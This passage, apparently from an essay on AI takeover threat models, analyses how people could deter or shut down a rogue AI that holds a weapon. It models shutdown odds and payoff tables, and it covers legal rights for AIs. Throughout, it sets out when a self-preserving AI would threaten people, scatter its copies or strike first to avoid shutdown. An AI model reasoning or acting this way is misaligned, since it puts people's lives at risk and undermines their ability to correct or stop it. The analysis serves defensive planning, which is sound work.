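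With the main example's limit of 0.1D, people should refuse to leave the AI alone if they have more than about a 17% chance of stopping every copy. They clearly should refuse if the copies are at one or ten known sites. If there are ten copies at unknown sites, people might do better to agree for a short time and use that time to search.

If people know where all ten sites are, they can also try again wherever the first attempt fails. A second attempt with the same odds would raise their chance of stopping every copy from 60% to about 98%. However, an AI that survived the first attempt would know it was under attack and could use its weapon before the second. Cutting the power everywhere at once is therefore worth a lot of preparation. A second attempt also wouldn't stop copies that people haven't found.

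The table counts one surviving copy as a complete failure, which is too pessimistic. A copy running on a few stolen chips would be far less capable than an AI with a gigawatt data center, and it would have more trouble becoming self-sufficient. The table is also too optimistic because it leaves out the damage a shutdown might do. That damage hardly matters when shutting down one site, but it could outweigh the benefit of a worldwide search and blackout. Even if every copy were stopped, the weapon would remain, and a human accomplice or an automatic device might still be able to release it.

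Governments can do the most to improve their chances before an AI makes any threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states track advanced AI chips, using inventories and chips that can report their location. This would leave fewer places where an AI could run undetected. Gruetzemacher recommends human-controlled physical switches that can quickly shut down energy infrastructure. Operators could practise using them first at the largest data centers, where shutting down a single site would deprive an AI of the most computing power.

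## Building a counter-threat that could deter an AI

If people know where an AI is running, they can probably cut its power or destroy the site. But this won't deter the AI from making threats unless it cares about losing its data centers, believes it will lose them if it makes a threat, and expects to keep them if it doesn't.

### A simple model

Suppose an AI is deciding whether to make a threat. Its baseline prospects, b, are what it expects to get if it makes no threat at all. If it does make one, people give in with chance p, and the AI gains g. If they refuse, they destroy its data centers with chance h, which takes away a share m of what it values. Making the threat is therefore worth

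pg + (1 − p)(1 − hm)b.

Counter-deterrence works if this is less than b. The table compares three AIs, with p at 0.2, g at 1 and h at 0.8.

| The AI's position | b | m | Value of threatening | Does the counter-threat deter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair prospects, all of which depend on its data centers | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Fair prospects, with working copies somewhere safe | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.38 | No |
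| Expects people to delete it soon | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.22 | No |

Threatening to destroy an AI's data centers won't deter it if it has copies elsewhere or expects to be deleted anyway, because in either case it has little to lose.

A harsher punishment would not deter the AI that expects deletion. Even if it were certain to lose everything after a refusal, making the threat would be worth 0.2 to it, twice the 0.1 it expects if it makes no threat. To deter it, people would have to improve its prospects or become less likely to give in. If the chance that they give in fell from 20% to 5%, the threat would be worth only 0.08, and the same counter-threat would work. A believable policy of refusing demands therefore makes a counter-threat more effective.

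In the model, a milder punishment can also work if it is more certain. A 95% chance of losing 65% of what it values would still deter the AI in the first row. This is useful because people may hesitate to carry out the harshest punishment.

### Whether the AI would mind losing its data centers

As Shulman told Patel, an AI that doesn't mind losing individual copies may be much harder than a state to deter with mutually assured destruction. Patel compared such an AI to an ant colony, whose workers readily die to protect the queen because she passes on their genes. One surviving copy could play the queen's role.

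But an AI that is indifferent to its copies can still care about its plans, and it needs at least one running copy to carry them out. So m could be high even for an AI with no wish to survive for its own sake, provided people could stop all its working copies. A very patient AI might still accept being stopped in the hope that somebody would run a stored copy decades later.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, are more doubtful that deterrence would work. They work at or with Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Deterrence requires an opponent that notices threats, weighs costs and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and they think a powerful, self-preserving AI outside human control is unlikely to respond this way. They expect sanctions, lawsuits and even military force to lose much of their effect once such an AI could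 copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy.

The second part of this argument is stronger than the first. An AI that can plan a campaign of coercion can presumably understand a threat against itself, and one that wants to preserve itself has something to lose. An AI with its own secure computers and energy would be hard to punish, but the single-weapon AI does not have them yet. Counter-deterrence is therefore most promising early on and will probably stop working if the AI becomes self-sufficient.

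Besides targeting data centers, people could threaten to erase an AI's stored copies or retrain them to pursue different goals. An AI that cares about its goals should mind retraining about as much as deletion. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) suggests a "dead-hand" system that could cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Salib and Goldstein think losing those chips could harm AIs severely but be only a modest setback for people, who do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware.

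A threat to stop the world's chip production would matter most to an AI with long-term plans. The chips an AI already had would keep working for years, so one with short-term plans might ignore the threat. A system that could stop production would also be a tempting target for hackers, including the AI.

### Whether people would carry out the counter-threat

An AI might doubt that people would destroy their own data centers. The owners would object to the cost, and so would customers who depended on the sites. *AI Sovereignty (2026)*, which is about rivalry between states, points out that the same AI systems can serve both military and economic purposes. People might even need the data centers to develop a treatment for the disease the AI was threatening to release.

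Some of the other AIs on the site might be harmless. If people destroyed them along with the guilty one, well-behaved AIs elsewhere could conclude that good behaviour would not protect them. Cutting the power to selected machines would be cheaper and fairer than bombing the building, but it would work only if people could tell which machines the guilty AI was using.

Location also matters, because attacking another country's data centers could start a war. Generous and colleagues ask how escalatory this would be, and whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets in wartime. They recommend that countries agree on rules beforehand. The most useful rule against a rogue AI would be for each government to shut down the sites on its own territory, because the AI would then have less reason to expect governments to hesitate.

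The AI's weapon is probably the biggest reason for people not to carry out a threat to delete the AI. On the earlier estimates, trying to delete the AI raises the chance that it tries to use its weapon from about 3% to 30%. If the weapon has a 50% chance of working, trying to delete the AI adds 0.135D to the expected harm, where D is the weapon's damage.

In the earlier shutdown example, stopping every copy was worth 0.6D, so the attempt is worthwhile only if it has at least a 22.5% chance of success. People had a much better chance than that with one or ten known sites, but a worse one with ten copies in unknown places. So the AI should believe the counter-threat only if people know where its copies are. An AI that could work this out would try to scatter its copies before making any demands.

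If deleting a hostile AI is worthwhile after it makes a threat, it may be worthwhile beforehand too. An AI that expects people to delete it as soon as they discover its goals has little to lose, so the counter-threat won't deter it. People therefore need a reason to leave a misaligned AI running, or at least preserve it, if it behaves well, and the AI has to know about that reason.

### Keeping some punishment in reserve

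If people respond to a mere threat by deleting everything they can find, they have nothing left to deter the AI from using its weapon. Salib and Goldstein make a related point about laws that would punish AIs for bad behaviour. An AI that expects to be deleted anyway has no further reason to fear a fine or a criminal penalty, just as a murderer already facing execution has no legal reason to spare a witness.

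A graded counter-threat avoids this problem. People could take away some of the AI's computing power if it makes a threat, and take away everything only if it uses the weapon. But a mild punishment deters only an AI with good prospects. If the other figures stay the same, b has to be above about 0.51 for the counter-threat to work when people would take away 30% of what the AI values, compared with about 0.26 when they would take away 90%.

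People could also make the final punishment partly automatic by building data centers that stop unless human operators regularly act to keep them running. If the weapon killed most of the operators, the AI's computers would stop without anyone deciding to retaliate. The AI would then have less reason to hope that frightened survivors would spare it. But an epidemic or a storm that kept staff away could shut down harmless sites, and the AI might find a way around the controls. The system also wouldn't punish an AI that made a threat and never carried it out.

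### Why a conflict might have no natural limits

Graded punishment works better if both sides recognise the same stopping points. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein argues that a war with AIs would lack many of the limits that keep human wars from escalating. Human enemies can often stop at a river or a border, or avoid nuclear weapons, without a formal agreement. Schelling observed that such limits work because they are easy to recognise and each side expects the other to respect them.

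They also tend to work when both sides have similar things to protect. Two countries at war can each spare the other's cities in the hope of saving their own. AIs may have no cities, and they may not divide into soldiers and civilians, since any general-purpose AI could join the fighting. People would then have nothing equivalent to spare in return. Some data centers are also inside human cities, where people might be unable to attack an AI without killing other people.

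Goldstein's example gives each side a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Both sides do best if both limit the war, but with these payoffs each should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other will. In wars between humans, shared customs can give each side that confidence, but no such customs would exist in the first war between people and AIs.

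Goldstein suggests creating the missing limits deliberately. One of his ideas comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that countries publish "price lists" for attacks. People could match each human city to a group of AI computers and announce that if the AI destroyed a city, they would destroy the matching computers. Goldstein also suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, so both sides would have a border to respect.

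Neither idea fits the single-weapon AI very well. A price list might help against a weapon that destroys one city at a time, but a pandemic would spread beyond any one city. A separate territory would give the AI something to lose, but also a place to build robots and weapons with less human supervision.

A clear series of escalating human responses looks more practical. People could cut a site's network connection first, then its power, and erase the AI only as a last resort. An AI that had lost only its connection would know that worse punishments remained, and people could restore the connection if it cooperated.

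### How fear of a strike can make an AI act first

Preparing to strike an AI can make it more dangerous if it thinks the strike will come whatever it does. Saklakov (2026) shows this with a simple model in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. An AI receives one unit of reward for each period it keeps running, and it values each period's reward slightly less than the one before. In each period, there is some chance that people shut it down permanently. The AI can end that risk by seizing control from people, but it takes a one-time penalty for doing so.

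The table uses Saklakov's formula for an AI that values each period's reward 1% less than the last. A cost of 49 means the AI would give up 49 periods' worth of reward to take control.

| Chance of shutdown each period | Highest cost the AI would pay to take control |
|---|---|
| 0% | None |
| 0.1% | 8 |
| 1% | 49 |
| 10% | 90 |

In this model, an AI that is sure people will never shut it down has no reason to fight. As the risk of shutdown rises, the AI will accept greater losses to avoid it. People who see the AI becoming more hostile may prepare more openly to shut it down, which gives it even more reason to act.

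Saklakov also considers what people do if they know the AI's incentives. If the AI would lose nothing by fighting, people have reason to shut it down first, so there is no stable peace. If it would lose by fighting, peace is possible but not guaranteed, because people could still wrongly suspect the AI and shut it down. Saklakov adds that checking a complex AI's incentives may be too hard in practice.

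The model assumes that an attempt to take control always succeeds, which far overstates the chances of an AI with one weapon. If an attempt instead succeeded half the time and failure left the AI with nothing, the AI would do slightly better to cooperate at a 1% risk of shutdown, even if the fighting itself did it no harm. At a 10% risk, it would still do much better to fight. A weak AI can therefore cooperate while it is fairly safe but fight when it expects to be shut down soon.

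A similar problem appears in the deterrence model. The AI in the first row of the table gives up its threat because its prospects without it, 0.3, are slightly better than the 0.27 it would expect from threatening. That advantage would disappear if the AI thought people were more than about 12% likely to destroy its data centers even if it made no threat.

If an AI that depends on human workers acted first, it would probably make its threat early or copy itself to more places. An early threat could start the confrontation people hoped to avoid.

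People therefore have to choose between deterring the AI and removing it. Removal works best as a surprise, while deterrence requires reassuring the AI that it is safe if it behaves. If people promise safety while visibly preparing to delete the AI, they lose the surprise and give it a reason to threaten them. Shutdown drills will alarm the AI less if operators hold them regularly at every large data center, whether or not they suspect a particular AI.

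People also need to be careful about what they publish. Generous and colleagues warn that companies train AIs on public discussions of how to detect and counter malicious AI, and compare this to giving an enemy one's war plans. A threat can't deter an AI that has never heard of it, so governments should publish what would trigger a shutdown and what an AI would lose, but they can keep secret how they would find its copies.

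### Giving the AI more to lose

Improving the AI's baseline prospects may deter it more than making the punishment worse. Salib and Goldstein explain that present law makes improving those prospects difficult because an AI is its owner's property, which the owner can delete or retrain at will. A company has good reason to replace a misaligned AI with a more obedient one, which gives the AI an incentive to resist.

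In the model, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as a human attack. The table shows what each side gets.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

Both sides would be better off with peace than with mutual attack. But each gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

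The reward of 5,000 for a successful attack looks too high for an AI that needs human workers. If the reward were only 2,000, the AI would prefer peace as long as people left it alone. But people would still gain by attacking, and an AI that expected an attack would do better to fight back. So even an AI that depends on people may need some protection from them before peace becomes its best choice.

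Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be deleted would be fragile, because it makes AIs better off mainly at people's expense, so people would always be tempted to take it back. The right also works only if there is enough to share. The AI must get more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to fighting, and people must get more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the AI alone. Both can get enough if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is only 3,999.

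One proposal is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. An AI could design a vaccine in exchange for some computing power to use as it liked, and a court could enforce the deal. A contract not to attack each other would be useless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But small trades could still give both sides a reason not to attack, because the gains add up. For example, if each trade is worth 3 units to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000, each side gains more from 1,667 trades than from attacking.

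That calculation assumes the trading lasts. Salib and Goldstein say that if the sides valued later trades less, they would need more trades. But if each trade had a 0.1% chance of being the last, the expected total would be only 3,000, and allowing more trades would not raise it. An AI that expects a shutdown soon would therefore gain little from the promise of long-term trade. Even in their favourable case, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because neither side wants peace if it expects the other to attack.

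Some evidence suggests that trade makes conflict less likely. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But people on both sides of those conflicts need many of the same things, while an AI might want very little that people can keep supplying.

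Trade could help counter-deterrence by improving the AI's prospects and giving people more to take away. A court could fine an AI that owned property, or ban it from some kinds of business as it might disbar a dishonest lawyer. Salib and Goldstein would base penalties on how much a violation could help an AI escape control, since a dangerous step might do no immediate harm.

### Whether the AI would believe a promise

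An offer of better treatment helps only if the AI believes it. Suppose an AI has prospects of 0.1, and people promise something that would raise them to 0.3. With the main example's severe punishment and its chance of people giving in, the AI would have to be about 79% sure that people would keep the promise before the counter-threat could deter it. If people were only 10% likely to give in, the AI would have to be about 17% sure.

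The AI would have many reasons to doubt that its legal protection would last. Governments might change, or people might decide to delete the AI while they still could. Salib and Goldstein offer readers the reassurance that people would probably unite to withdraw AI rights after a frightening incident. That prospect could worry an AI, especially if a different AI might cause the incident. Laws should therefore make clear that an AI won't lose its protection because of what an unrelated AI did.

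Writers disagree about how strong the protection should be. *Against Coercion (2026)* proposes that AIs should own their weights and the computing power they need to exist, and that nobody should be able to take this property away. It argues that AIs would stay loyal to this arrangement partly because it would also protect them from one another. But if courts enforced that right strictly, people could not lawfully carry out a counter-threat against the AI's computers.

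*AI Rights with an Off-Switch (2026)* argues that AI rights don't have to rule out an off-switch. Human rights often conflict, and courts settle these conflicts by balancing the rights and following fair procedures. A workable emergency procedure might let officials suspend a dangerous AI immediately but require a hearing before anyone erased it. An AI with a good defence would then have some reason to accept suspension.

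A promise to keep an AI's stored copy no matter what the AI does also weakens deterrence, because people can no longer threaten to delete the copy. They should instead promise to keep it on the condition that the AI doesn't use its weapon, and perhaps to run the AI again later if it discloses where the weapon is.

### Whether better treatment would reward threats

If people offer rights or computing power only after an AI has threatened them, other AIs may learn that threats work. In the deterrence model, such an offer would also raise the value of threatening rather than the AI's baseline prospects. To avoid both problems, people should make the same offer to AIs that have made no threat, and withdraw it from any AI that makes one.

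Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late. A company that shares the profits of an AI it could easily control gives up money it could have kept, so its offer is more believable than one it makes in a panic. Early rights would also be granted before any AI could demand them with a weapon.

The most serious objection is that trade could help an AI become powerful enough to stop needing people. Salib and Goldstein accept this risk. They suggest forbidding AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence, and requiring them to report how they use their computing power. But an AI that has secretly built a weapon has shown that it can evade such supervision. Legal protections therefore look more useful for discouraging AIs from acquiring such a weapon than for dealing with an AI that already has one.

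### A checklist for counter-deterrence

1. **Find out where the AI runs and what it wants.** If it has working copies that people can't reach, they should not rely on threats against the data centers they know about.
2. **Make sure people can act without the AI's help.** Operators need physical switches and a way to communicate that the AI has never controlled.
3. **Agree who gives the order.** Each government should be ready to shut down sites on its own territory and have a way to ask others to do the same.
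4. **Set graded punishments.** People should save the most severe for an AI that uses its weapon.
5. **Publish the conditions.** AIs should know what would trigger each punishment, though not how people would find their copies.
6. **Offer a future to AIs that behave.** Companies can start by making modest promises to current models, such as preserving their weights, and keeping them.
7. **Withdraw the offer after a threat.** People can still leave the AI a reason not to use its weapon, such as the survival of a stored copy.
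8. **Choose between deterring the AI and removing it.** If people decide to remove it, they should not announce the decision or do it one site at a time.
9. **Keep looking for the weapon and preparing treatments.** Counter-deterrence may fail, and these measures would still save lives if it did.
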